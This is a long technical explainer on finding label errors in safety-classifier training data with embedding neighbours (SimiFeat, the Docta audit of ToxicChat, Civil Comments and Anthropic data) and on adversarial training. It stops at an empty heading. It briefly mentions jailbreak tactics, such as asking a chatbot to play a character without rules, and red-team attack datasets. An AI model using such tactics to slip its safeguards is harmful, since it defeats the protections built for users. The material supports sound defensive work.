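# Embedding-based data cleaning and adversarial training for toxicity and harmful-request classifiers

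## What the classifiers learn from, and how wrong labels get in

A toxicity classifier decides whether a piece of text is abusive. A harmful-request classifier labels a user's message to a chatbot as safe or harmful, where "harmful" includes polite requests for help with a crime as well as insults. Both learn from labeled examples, and some of the labels are wrong. Data cleaning means finding the wrong labels and deciding whether to correct or remove them. One group of methods finds them with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar lists.

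A chatbot's classifier usually checks either the user's message before the main model processes it or the main model's reply. *Truth Lies Deep* (2026) calls the first an input guardrail and the second an output guardrail. Most current classifiers are language models themselves. As *Opir* (2026) describes, developers usually take a general-purpose model and fine-tune it (train it further on labelled examples) until it answers with a verdict in a fixed format, typically after reading a written policy. Smaller encoder models, which classify text but do not write it, are a cheaper alternative. The guard models in *TRACE* (2026) range from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and their training sets from 10,500 examples to 2.8 million. A handful of people can read the smallest of these sets, but few teams could afford to have people read 2.8 million examples, so software writes or labels much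 of the data.

Developers often combine cleaning with adversarial training. An adversarial example is a text written or chosen because the classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial training adds such texts to the training data with correct labels and retrains the classifier. The new version fails on different texts, and developers can repeat the process. People can write the attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to talk chatbots into harmful output, and released 38,961 of the attacks for others to train on. A language model can also write them. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) rewarded a generator for prompts on which their classifier had high loss. Loss grows as the classifier gives less probability to the recorded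 label, so it is also high when the classifier is right and the recorded label is wrong.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is typically a list of several hundred numbers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, a study of label errors in safety datasets, computed theirs with all-mpnet-base-v2, a publicly downloadable general-purpose model. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists position by position, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths. The score is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles, and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

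Suppose a toy model gives each text just two numbers:

- "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?" gets (3, 4).
- "How do I pick the lock on my own front door?" gets (4, 3).
- "Give me a recipe for lentil soup." gets (4, −3).

Each arrow has length 5. The two lock questions score (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, so they are close neighbours. The neighbour's lock and the soup score (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0.

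The numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic. The two lock questions are nearly identical, yet most policies would label them differently. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) contains pairs built around this problem. In one pair, a message spreads a rumour that shrimp and lemon juice together produce arsenic, and a harmless message debunks the rumour in overlapping words. Closeness in an embedding is therefore sometimes only weak evidence that two texts deserve the same label.

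### Precision, recall, F1 and AUPR

A set of 1,000 messages might contain 70 harmful ones. If a classifier flags 60 messages and 45 of those are harmful, its precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is 45/60 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of harmful messages that it flags, is 45/70, or about 0.64. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 0.69 here. Accuracy would be a poor guide because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 93% of the time.

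Most classifiers produce a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a message counts as harmful. F1 measures performance at one threshold, while the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarizes it across all of them. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold is lowered. AUPR is 1 when every harmful message scores above every safe one. In the example, a random ordering would get about 0.07, the share of harmful messages. *GradSafe* (2024), a method for detecting attempts to trick a chatbot, uses AUPR as its main measure. A better-placed threshold can raise F1 even when the ranking of messages, and so AUPR, stays the same or gets slightly worse. Ilin and colleagues saw this on one dataset after a round of cleaning.

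### How ToxicChat was built

ToxicChat is a standard test dataset for harmful-request classifiers. Lin, Wang and colleagues made it (*TOXICCHAT*, 2023) because earlier toxicity data came mostly from social media, where people post opinions. People talking to a chatbot ask questions and give instructions, and a detector that looks for rude words would miss a request to rank races by IQ.

Lin and colleagues randomly sampled messages that users sent to the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between March 30 and April 12, 2023. They kept only the first message of each conversation, dropped messages that were shorter than three words or not in English, and masked personal details. The dataset has 10,166 requests, of which about 720 (7.10%) are toxic and about 180 (1.75%) are jailbreaking. Jailbreaking here means deliberately tricking the chatbot into toxic output, often with harmless-looking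 text such as an invitation to play a character who has no rules. The annotators noticed these cases early on and gave them a separate label.

Four researchers from the team annotated the requests. On a trial set of 720 requests they agreed 96.11% of the time, but two people who each flagged 7% of the requests at random would still agree on about 87%. The researchers disagreed on 28 requests, which is a lot given that only 52 in the sample were toxic. In the main round, two annotators reviewed each request and discussed their disagreements. The team then had GPT-4 recheck the requests marked non-toxic, which could catch missed toxicity but not harmless requests wrongly marked toxic.

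For *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the team first ran the requests through Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector trained on online comments. They labelled every request that scored below 10^−1.43 (about 0.04) non-toxic without reading it. In the first stage of collection, this spared them from reading 4,668 of 7,599 requests, or about 60%. A second stage added 2,756 requests, all labelled by hand. The released data contains 5,634 human-annotated requests. The other 4,532, or 45%, are labelled non-toxic based only on their Perspective scores.

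In the trial, the filter missed 1 toxic example out of 48. (A toxicity rate of 7.22% among 720 requests gives 52 toxic examples, a difference that Lin and colleagues do not explain.) At that rate, it would have missed about eleven of the roughly 540 toxic requests expected in the first stage. But 48 examples are too few for a reliable estimate, and the result is also compatible with a true miss rate of 10%, which would mean more than fifty missed requests. The team had also chosen the cut-off using the same 720 requests, which tends to make the estimated miss rate slightly too low. The missed requests would mostly be toxic in ways that do not resemble a rude comment, which is the kind of toxicity ToxicChat was meant to capture, because a detector trained on online comments is most likely to give those requests a low score.

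The team split the data at random into a training half and a test half. There is no validation set, which developers normally use to choose thresholds and decide when to stop training. Anyone who needs one has to take it from the training half, because choosing a threshold on the test half would inflate the test score. Random splitting can also put the same text in both halves if the data contains duplicates. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, contains many jailbreaking prompts that users had copied word for word from social media.

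Lin and colleagues scored classifiers on only the human-annotated part of the test half, and later work has mostly done the same. *Granite Guardian* (2024) and *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* both do, and both count a request as harmful if either its toxicity label or its jailbreaking label is positive. That leaves 2,853 test requests, of which 362 (12.7%) are harmful. This share is well above the rate in the whole dataset because the easy negatives are excluded. Using only human-annotated requests also keeps errors from the Perspective filter out of the usual test score, but those errors remain in the training half, where a classifier can learn from them.

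ToxicChat has more than one version. These two papers use version 0124, while *GradSafe* uses version 1123, so anyone comparing published scores should check the version first.

### How labels go wrong

A label error is a label that is wrong under the dataset's own stated policy. This differs from policy mismatch, where a label is right under one definition of harm but wrong under another. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes most of the disagreements in its audit of ToxicChat to policy mismatch. Label errors have several sources.

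Human annotators mislabel some comments. In Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments, Zhu and colleagues found a remark labeled "toxic" that called an analogy silly and flawed, and one labeled "non-toxic" that told a professor he had blood on his hands. Some errors come from carelessness, and others from annotators applying different standards, such as one flagging only explicit abuse while another also flags milder trolling. Collecting more judgments per comment would help, but at 1.5 cents each, ten judgments per comment for each of the dataset's seven categories would cost roughly two million dollars.

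The cleaning algorithm that Zhu and colleagues used marked an average of 6.16% of labels as wrong across eleven safety datasets, with a range from about 2% to 15%. People checked only a sample of those labels, so the figure is the algorithm's estimate, but it is plausible. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that an average of 3.4% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten popular datasets, most of which deal with plainer questions than what counts as harmful. Safety benchmarks also contain doubtful labels. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small safety classifier, reports that a substantial share of a sample of the classifier's apparent mistakes on five benchmarks came from labels that were ambiguous or arguably wrong.

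Automatic labelling is the second source, and the Perspective filter in ToxicChat is a mild case of it. Detectors disagree a good deal. Two detectors run on the user messages in *WildChat* flagged 8.12% and 6.05% of them, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Labelling a dataset with one detector instead of the other would noticeably change which messages count as toxic.

Language models can do much better as labellers, at least on easy material. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model labelled about 125,000 conversations between programmers. People reviewed the 1,874 conversations that a second check had marked as doubtful and changed 169 labels. They found 11 errors in a sample of 5,000 from the rest, and the researchers put overall accuracy at 99.9%. High accuracy is easier to reach when most conversations are harmless, though,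 and 155 of the 169 corrections were for toxic conversations that the model had missed.

Disguised requests are harder to label correctly. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) compares new human judgments with the existing labels in WildGuardMix, a large set of prompts for training safety classifiers. The annotators agreed with 72.5% of the labels. They judged 15.2% of the prompts harmful that were labelled safe in the dataset, and 12.3% safe that were labelled harmful. Changes from safe to harmful were much more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among ordinary ones (7.0%), which fits the paper's explanation that disguises fool automatic labellers more than they fool people. The 27.5% of labels that annotators disagreed with are not necessarily all errors, because annotators could also answer that they were uncertain, and the comparison counts those answers as either "harmful" or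 "safe".

A label that is correct for a whole conversation can also be wrong for the individual exchanges in it. Ganguli and colleagues asked each attacker, at the end of a conversation, to rate from 0 to 4 how successfully they had made the chatbot say something bad. Zhu and colleagues turned these ratings into labels, counting the bottom two as harmless, then split the conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange its conversation's label. As a result, one exchange is labeled "harmful" even though the user says only that they need help coming up with a plan and the chatbot asks what kind of help.

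The same ratings cause the opposite error when they are used to classify requests. If an attacker asks for something terrible and the chatbot refuses, the attack has failed, so it gets a low rating and the request is labeled "harmless". BeaverTails, another popular dataset, has a related problem because its labels describe the chatbot's response. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) points out that an unsafe response does not establish that the prompt was malicious.

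Inherited labels may be the least accurate of the human-made ones. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the two datasets with the highest estimated error rates are Anthropic's harmlessness data, at 15.11%, and the red-team conversations, at 12.36%. Annotators of the harmlessness data had correctly picked the less harmful of two conversations, but the study labeled that conversation "harmless" even when both were harmful. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the noise in that dataset to this splitting of pairs.

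The last source of wrong labels is a generator that does not follow its instructions. Ilin and colleagues produced a million synthetic requests, half meant to be safe and half unsafe, and labeled each according to the instruction used to generate it. They call these labels weak. After they trained a generator with rewards for confusing the classifier, its supposedly safe prompts included a question about how to manipulate people into believing that something is happening. Refusals can also cause errors. Several commercial and open models declined to write harmful examples for *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*, and a refusal labeled "harmful" would be mislabeled.

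The error rate depends heavily on how carefully the instructions are written. *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (2026) covers generated text-message scams, each labeled by how the victim responded, for example by rejecting the scammer quickly. In the project's first dataset, 49.8% of these labels did not match the conversation. After the researchers rewrote the prompts and character profiles, they audited the new labels and corrected 439 of 10,985, about 4%. A second audit with broader rules flagged 5,734 more possible mismatches, which the researchers left for later because they could not yet tell which were real.

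## Finding suspect labels by comparing each example with its neighbours

Rereading 10,000 messages to find a few hundred wrong labels takes about as much work as labelling the messages did. It is faster to start with the messages whose labels differ from those of similar messages. If a message is labelled harmful and nine of the ten messages most similar to it are labelled safe, either the message differs from its neighbours in a way that matters or somebody labelled it wrongly. A person can often tell which by reading it.

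*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2022) turned this idea into a method called SimiFeat. Most earlier methods train a classifier on the noisy data and look for labels that contradict its predictions. But a large neural network can memorize a wrong label and then predict it, so these methods can miss the error. SimiFeat requires no training and uses only an embedding and a recorded label for each example.

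Zhu, Dong and Liu tested SimiFeat on a version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in which paid workers had mislabelled about 16% of the pictures. SimiFeat found the wrong labels with an F1 of 83%, against 65% for the best of the methods that trained a classifier. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong labels that the method flags. Zhu and colleagues later used SimiFeat in Docta, the tool behind their audit of eleven safety datasets.

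### Scoring one label

The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every text.
2. For each text, find the k other texts with the highest cosine similarity. Zhu, Dong and Liu used k = 10.
3. Work out what share of these neighbours has each recorded label.
4. Score the text's own recorded label against those shares.
5. Flag the texts with the lowest scores.

Step 4 uses cosine similarity again, this time to compare lists of label shares instead of embeddings. If 7 of a message's 10 neighbours are labelled safe and 3 are labelled harmful, the neighbours' label distribution is (0.7, 0.3). The message's own label is written as (1, 0) if safe and (0, 1) if harmful. A harmful label scores 0.3 / √(0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.3 / 0.762 = 0.39, while a safe label would score 0.7 / 0.762 = 0.92.

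SimiFeat has two variants, which differ in step 5. The vote variant flags every label that the majority of neighbours contradicts, so it would flag the harmful label here. The rank variant sorts all the examples with the same recorded label by score and flags the lowest-scoring ones, with the number based on a separate estimate of how many of those labels are wrong. Whether it flags a harmful label that scores 0.39 depends on that estimate and on how many harmful labels score lower.

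With only two classes, the cosine formula ranks examples in the same order as the plain share of agreeing neighbours, but with three or more the order can differ. Zhu, Dong and Liu give an example that compares a wrong label with a correct one. The wrong label is shared by 40% of neighbours, and the other 60% belong to a single other class. The correct label is shared by only 34%, in a neighbourhood split almost evenly between three classes. By plain share, the correct label looks more suspicious. The cosine formula scores the wrong label 0.55 and the correct one 0.59, so it correctly ranks the wrong label as more suspicious.

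With ten neighbours and two classes, there are only eleven possible scores, so hundreds of examples can tie at the cut-off. Giving closer neighbours more weight breaks most of the ties. Zhu, Dong and Liu also ran the procedure 21 times on randomly altered copies of the images and kept only the flags raised in more than half of the runs.

### Estimating how many labels are wrong

The rank variant requires the number of wrong labels of each kind, which it estimates from the noise transition matrix. This matrix gives the probability that an example of each true class receives each recorded label. With two classes, it has two unknown error rates: the share of truly safe examples labelled harmful and the share of truly harmful examples labelled safe. The share of all examples that are truly harmful is also unknown. Measuring how often neighbours' labels agree makes it possible to estimate all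 three values without knowing the true classes.

The estimate assumes that an example and its two nearest neighbours belong to the same true class, and that each of the three gets its label independently. Suppose that 10% of examples are truly harmful, that 5% of the safe ones have a harmful label, and that 20% of the harmful ones have a safe label. A harmful example then gets a harmful label with probability 0.8, and a safe example gets one with probability 0.05. This predicts how often harmful labels occur alone and together:

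- An example has a harmful label in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5% of cases.
- An example and its nearest neighbour both have one in 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 6.6% of cases.
- An example and both neighbours all have one in 0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ = 5.1% of cases.

In practice, the software counts these patterns in the data, then searches for the values of the three unknown numbers that best predict those counts.

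Pairs of neighbours would not be enough. If 20% of examples were truly harmful, with 1.25% of the safe ones labelled harmful and 42.5% of the harmful ones labelled safe, the first two percentages would be exactly the same, and only the third would differ, at 3.8% instead of 5.1%. Even with all three percentages, the equations have a mirror-image solution in which 90% of examples are truly harmful and 95% of those are labelled safe. Ruling it out requires assuming that labels are right more often than wrong.

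Bayes' rule then turns the error rates into a number of labels to flag. The probability that a harmful label is correct is the share of examples that are harmful and have a harmful label, divided by the share that have a harmful label for any reason: (0.1 × 0.8) / 0.125 = 0.64. The other 36% are wrong. For safe labels, the same calculation gives (0.9 × 0.95) / 0.875 = 0.977, so about 2.3% are wrong. In a dataset of 10,000 examples:

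| | Safe label | Harmful label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 8,550 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Truly harmful | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,750 | 1,250 | 10,000 |

SimiFeat would flag the 450 lowest-scoring "harmful" labels and the 200 lowest-scoring "safe" ones. Annotators mislabelled only 5% of the safe messages, but there are nine times as many safe messages as harmful ones, so more than a third of the "harmful" labels are wrong.

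The matrix gives only the number of errors, and the scores are used to identify which labels are wrong. If the number is exactly right, each correct label among the 450 means that a wrong one was missed. Using a single matrix also assumes that errors are equally common throughout a class, but in WildGuardMix, for instance, annotators changed labels from safe to harmful much more often for adversarial prompts than for ordinary ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating the matrix separately within groups of similar texts, which should help if each group has enough examples.

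### When neighbours belong to different classes

Both the scores and the matrix depend on neighbours sharing a true class, a property that Zhu, Dong and Liu call clusterability. The two questions about picking locks in the previous section violate it.

A score can still be informative when most, but not all, of an example's neighbours share its class. With embeddings from CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text, a CIFAR-10 picture and its nearest neighbours all belonged to the same class only 64% of the time, yet SimiFeat found the human labelling errors with an F1 of 87%. With a weaker embedding, the figures were 36% and 75%.

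Using more neighbours averages out more of the wrong labels, but the extra neighbours are further away and more likely to belong to another class. Zhu, Dong and Liu worked through a case in which 40% of labels are wrong and 20% of five-neighbour groups contain more than one class. By their worst-case formula, going from 5 neighbours to 20 isn't worthwhile if more than 47% of the 20-neighbour groups are mixed.

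The matrix is more fragile, because the equations treat every disagreement between neighbours as a sign of label error. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 correctly labelled messages, 1,000 of them harmful, but the harmful messages are so scattered among safe ones that each of their neighbours is harmful only 40% of the time. Then 400 harmful messages have a harmful nearest neighbour, and 160 have two nearest neighbours that are both harmful. The equations can fit these counts perfectly with 2,500 truly harmful messages, of which 1,500 are labelled safe. The rank variant would therefore flag 1,500 correct safe labels. The vote variant would instead flag most of the harmful labels and leave most of the safe ones alone, because a harmful message with about four harmful neighbours out of ten usually has a majority of safe neighbours.

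#### Rare harms

The vote variant can flag correct labels when a type of harm is rare. Suppose a dataset contains four requests for help with secretly tracking a partner's phone, all correctly labelled harmful, among hundreds of ordinary questions about phones. Even if the embedding puts the four right next to each other, each has at most three neighbours from its own group. If its other seven neighbours are labelled safe, each request scores 0.39, as in the earlier example, and the vote variant flags all four. A type of harm needs at least seven examples before any of them can have six neighbours from its own group, which is a majority of the ten.

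The rank variant might keep the rare phone-tracking requests. If annotators gave harmful labels to 5% of safe messages, a typical mislabelled safe message has at most one neighbour with a harmful label, so it scores lower than these requests. But if the matrix overestimates the number of errors, the cut-off moves up and the requests fall below it. Removing them would leave the classifier with no examples of that harm.

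#### Near-duplicates that share a mistake

Copied text causes the opposite problem. If a dataset contains twelve copies of the same jailbreaking prompt and all twelve are wrongly labelled safe, each copy's ten nearest neighbours are other copies with the same label. Every label therefore scores 1, and the method misses the mistake. If an annotator had correctly labelled one copy harmful, that copy would score 0 and be the most suspicious example in the dataset.

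Deleting duplicates before looking for neighbours stops exact copies of an example from counting as its neighbours. It does not help when one labelling rule mislabels many different texts in the same way. For example, the toxic requests that the Perspective filter missed in ToxicChat probably share a feature such as polite wording. If they are also close together in the embedding, their labels will look correct because their neighbours have the same wrong label.

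#### Tests with few errors and unequal classes

Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, tested the rank variant on a cleaned version of VOC2012, which has very few errors. The dataset consists of photographs with 43,294 labelled boxes around objects. The method flagged between 1,794 and 4,671 boxes, depending on which of five embedding models it used. The team inspected all the flagged boxes and found 63 real errors in total, 39 of them among the 1,794 boxes flagged with the most selective model. Most of the other flags fell on objects that were partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture, which look unusual but had correct labels. In tests on CIFAR-10, the team traced the false alarms to the matrix, which overestimates the number of errors when there are few.

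The team then added errors on purpose. When they replaced labels at random, the method improved as errors became more common, and reached an F1 of about 0.95 with 40% of labels wrong. When they moved labels from each class to the next one on a list, F1 stopped improving at a 10% error rate and then fell to about 0.6. Nearly half of the boxes show people, and this change relabelled many of them as potted plants, a much smaller class. The estimated error rates for the two classes were similar although the real ones were very different, so the method flagged many correct labels on people. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are equal in size, results also got worse at high rates of this kind of error, because several neighbours often had the same wrong label.

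These results are for photographs, and text embeddings may behave differently. But safety datasets often have the features that caused trouble here: a small share of wrong labels, one class much larger than the other, and mistakes that repeat.

Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) tested SimiFeat on text in *AQuA*, a benchmark of methods for finding label errors. They added label errors to many kinds of data, including TweetEval, a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, and compared SimiFeat with three methods that train a model. SimiFeat came first overall. On the tweets, with errors added at random, its weighted F1 was 77.7%, compared with 75.3%, 75.2% and 58.9% for the others.

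SimiFeat's lead is less impressive than it sounds, because weighted F1 depends mostly on recognizing correct labels. It averages the scores for recognizing correct and wrong labels, weighted by how many there are of each. Across the benchmark's three error rates of 2%, 10% and 40%, a method that flagged nothing would average about 75.8%. On hate speech, SimiFeat scored about two points above that, and the other three methods scored slightly or far below it.

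### The Docta audit of eleven safety datasets

The audit by Zhu and colleagues is the largest application of the method to safety data. They treated the seven categories of Civil Comments as separate datasets and added four sets of chatbot conversations: BeaverTails, the related SafeRLHF, and Anthropic's harmlessness and red-team data. They embedded every text with all-mpnet-base-v2, estimated a matrix for each dataset, flagged the lowest-scoring labels and changed them. All figures are percentages:

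| Dataset | Harmless examples with a harmful label (estimated) | Harmful examples with a harmless label (estimated) | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments: toxicity | 29.7 | 22.7 | 4.82 |
| Civil Comments: severe toxicity | 26.5 | 35.7 | 5.40 |
| Civil Comments: obscene | 36.9 | 27.4 | 2.22 |
| Civil Comments: sexually explicit | 34.1 | 12.7 | 2.35 |
| Civil Comments: identity attack | 27.1 | 17.9 | 5.74 |
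| Civil Comments: insult | 30.4 | 22.0 | 4.39 |
| Civil Comments: threat | 32.9 | 18.4 | 3.95 |
| BeaverTails | 15.4 | 11.1 | 6.96 |
| SafeRLHF | 12.5 | 10.7 | 4.46 |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 49.8 | 50.2 | 15.11 |
| Anthropic red-team | 17.4 | 18.7 | 12.36 |

The last column averages 6.16%, the audit's headline figure, which is hard to reconcile with the estimated error rates in the other two columns. The overall share of wrong labels is a weighted average of those two rates, so it must lie between them. For toxicity, the rates imply that at least 22.7% of labels are wrong, yet Docta changed only 4.82%. In all eleven datasets, Docta changed fewer labels than even the lower rate implies. Zhu and colleagues describe the cleaning as conservative, but the procedure in their paper is supposed to flag the full number that the matrix implies.

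#### The matrix for toxic comments

The toxicity matrix also conflicts with the label counts. If 29.7% of non-toxic comments and 77.3% of toxic ones are labelled toxic, then at least 29.7% of all comments must be labelled toxic, however few truly are. But Zhu and colleagues put the ratio of harmless to harmful labels in Civil Comments at about ten to one, or roughly 9% harmful, and their appendix gives 86% non-toxic labels, or 14% toxic. Both shares are too low to fit the matrix. The other six Civil Comments matrices imply minimum shares of harmful labels between 26.5% and 36.9%, even for a category like threats.

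The appendix describes how the software estimates the matrix but does not explain the discrepancy. The software may have used a sample with roughly equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic labels, which would inflate the first error rate. In the 10,000-example dataset above, keeping all 1,250 harmful labels and an equal number of safe ones would raise the share of safe examples labelled harmful from 5% to 27%. But it would also lower the share of harmful examples labelled safe from 20% to about 3%, and Docta's estimate of that rate is 22.7%. Toxic comments with non-toxic neighbours could have pushed it back up. This explanation is a guess, and until someone reproduces the calculation, the Civil Comments matrices are not a reliable guide to how many labels are wrong.

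The definition of a toxic label also adds some uncertainty. Each comment in Civil Comments has a score giving the fraction of annotators who called it toxic, and Zhu and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.3. A comment that three out of ten annotators called toxic therefore counts as toxic, even though most disagreed. Near the cut-off, two very similar comments can easily get different labels without anyone making a clear mistake.

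#### What people found when they checked

Zhu and colleagues had in-house annotators recheck 1,000 comments that Docta had flagged for toxicity and 1,000 that it had not. Few studies check unflagged examples, but doing so is valuable because, as Goswami and colleagues point out, studies that show experts only the flagged examples can measure precision but not recall.

The annotators judged the original label wrong for 415 of the flagged comments and 189 of the unflagged ones, so a flagged label was about twice as likely to be wrong. Zhu and colleagues conclude that Docta detects 69% of the errors (415 of 604). However, half of the comments in this sample were flagged, compared with under 5% in the whole dataset. If the same error rates hold across the dataset, flagged errors make up 2% of all comments and unflagged errors 18%. About a fifth of all toxicity labels would then be wrong, and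 Docta would have found only a tenth of the errors.

A second check, on 200 randomly chosen comments, suggests a lower error rate of about 9%. A human annotator who had also seen ChatGPT's explanations agreed with about 91% of the original labels. The estimates for this dataset therefore range from about 5% (the labels changed) to at least 22.7% (the matrix), with the two human checks giving 9% and 20%. Differences in standards probably account for some of the spread, because a single annotator has no reason to draw the line where three in ten of the original annotators did.

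#### Why splitting pairs ruined the harmlessness labels

The matrix for Anthropic's harmlessness data is the most extreme. Harmless and harmful conversations both have a harmful label 49.8% of the time, so the label is no better than chance at telling them apart. Zhu and colleagues summarize each matrix in a "credibility" score, which is 100 if every label is right and 0 if every label is reversed. This dataset scores 50, compared with 73.6 for toxicity.

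Zhu and colleagues split each pair of conversations, labelling the less harmful one harmless and the other harmful. One of the two labels is therefore wrong whenever both conversations are harmful or both are harmless. If every pair in a dataset were like that, half the labels would be wrong.

Splitting the pairs also makes the data especially unsuitable for a method based on neighbours. Most of the paired conversations differ only in the chatbot's last reply, so their embeddings are likely to be very close, which gives each conversation a near neighbour with the opposite label. The equations would treat this as heavy label noise even for pairs in which one conversation is harmful and the other is not.

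After Docta changed 15.11% of the labels, the estimated error rates fell to about 23%. Cleaning cannot have reduced the actual errors that much, since if half of the labels were wrong at the start, changing 15% of all labels would leave about 35% wrong even if every change was right. The estimates fell so far because they are based on how well neighbours agree, and Docta changes labels that disagree with their neighbours. Lower estimates after cleaning are therefore weak evidence that the labels have become more accurate.

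Zhu and colleagues also tried joining the two conversations in each pair into one text, with a label for which was more harmful, and Docta flagged only 5.4% of the pairs. *Docta* (2023), the tool's documentation, reports errors in 11,959 of 42,537 pairs (28%) for the same data, with only 484 listed as reversed. For the red-team data, it reports 3,165 errors in 38,961 conversations, about 8%. The paper reports 12.36%, but its dataset also includes the single exchanges cut from each conversation.

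## Choosing between pretrained and fine-tuned embeddings

The neighbour method's results depend on the embedding used to find the neighbours. A pretrained embedding comes from a general-purpose model that was not trained on the safety labels. A fine-tuned embedding comes from a model trained further to tell safe text from harmful text. Fine-tuned embeddings usually separate the two better, but the model may have learned from the same labels that the cleaning is supposed to check, including the wrong ones.

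### What each embedding places close together

Consider three messages:

- "How much antifreeze would kill my neighbour's dog?"
- "My dog drank antifreeze. How much is dangerous?"
- "How do I read my ex's email without her knowing?"

A pretrained embedding groups texts mainly by topic and wording, so it would probably place the two antifreeze questions together. Their correct labels differ, so each makes the other's label look slightly more suspicious. An embedding fine-tuned on safety labels would tend to move the first question away from the second and towards the third, because the first and third are both harmful.

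A classifier's embedding usually comes from the model's last hidden layer. The classifier draws a flat boundary through the embedding space to separate safe texts from harmful ones, and training adjusts the model until most examples fall on the side that matches their recorded labels.

Fine-tuning doesn't always produce good nearest neighbours. *Label Distribution Learning-Enhanced Dual-KNN for Text Classification* (2025) reports that ordinary text classifiers separate texts poorly when their labels are close in meaning, which makes the nearest neighbours less useful. Its method adds contrastive training, which pushes texts with different labels apart. The drawback for data cleaning is that this also pushes a mislabelled text away from its true class.

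### How a fine-tuned embedding can hide a wrong label

Suppose an annotator wrongly labels the question about the dog that drank antifreeze as harmful. In a pretrained embedding, nine of its ten nearest neighbours might be questions about sick pets, all labelled safe. The harmful label then scores 0.11, and the method flags it. But a model fine-tuned on this label for long enough can memorize it and move the question's embedding close to those of harmful requests. If nine of the ten nearest neighbours are then labelled harmful, the wrong label scores 0.99 and the method misses it.

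Memorization isn't always this complete. In *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025) corrupted 10% of the labels in a set of film reviews, trained the language model BERT on them, and compared embeddings from its last hidden layer. The mislabelled reviews were often still closer to their true class than to the wrong one. The researchers suggest that when only 5–10% of labels are wrong, the model memorizes them individually without moving the boundary between the classes much. Their theoretical argument is less convincing, because at one point they say that overfitting brings a mislabelled example closer to the wrong class.

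The labelling errors in these reviews were also random, whereas errors in safety data often follow a pattern. If an automatic filter has labelled hundreds of politely worded toxic requests safe, a model trained on those labels can learn the general rule that polite requests are safe and group all of them with the safe examples.

### Ways to limit memorization

#### Training the embedding on other data

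A team cleaning ToxicChat could fine-tune the embedding on WildGuardMix instead, so that the model isn't trained on ToxicChat's labels and can't memorize them. This takes one training run and a second labelled dataset, ideally with the same definition of harm. If the definitions differ, the neighbours will reflect the other dataset's policy, and some flagged examples will be policy mismatches rather than label errors.

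The embedding will probably also separate harmful text from benign text less well on the new data. Fomin (2026) measured this kind of loss in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. He trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models and evaluated them by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but averaged 0.912 when he held out each test dataset entirely. Results on some held-out datasets were very poor. For example, the classifier caught only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

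#### Computing embeddings out of fold

Out-of-fold embedding trains on the dataset's own labels, but no model embeds an example it trained on. The team splits the data into, say, five parts and trains five models, each on a different four of the parts. Each model then embeds the part left out of its training.

Separately trained models arrange their embeddings differently, so the cosine similarity between one model's embedding and another's is meaningless, and all the comparisons for an example have to use a single model. One option is to look for neighbours only within the held-out part, but that is only a fifth of the data. A harm with ten examples would have about two in each part, too few for their label to win a vote. The alternative is to have the same model embed the other four parts as well and search those. The held-out example's own label then has no effect on its embedding, although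 the model may have memorized its neighbours' labels. Copies of a text need to stay in the same part, or the model can learn a wrong label from one copy and apply it to another.

The main drawback of out-of-fold embeddings, which come from a model that didn't train on the examples it embeds, is that they take one training run per part of the data, and the benefit is uncertain. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared the two approaches on images and tables of data, using models' predictions instead of their embeddings. Each method flagged as many labels as there were errors, and was scored on the errors it missed. On photographs where annotators had got 9% of the labels wrong, one version of confident learning, which finds errors from a classifier's confidence, missed 77% of them when the model had trained on the examples it judged and 37%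 when it hadn't. But for most other methods, out-of-fold predictions were no better or were worse. The most reliable method averaged a model's predictions over all of training, without holding anything out, and missed 23%.

#### Stopping training early

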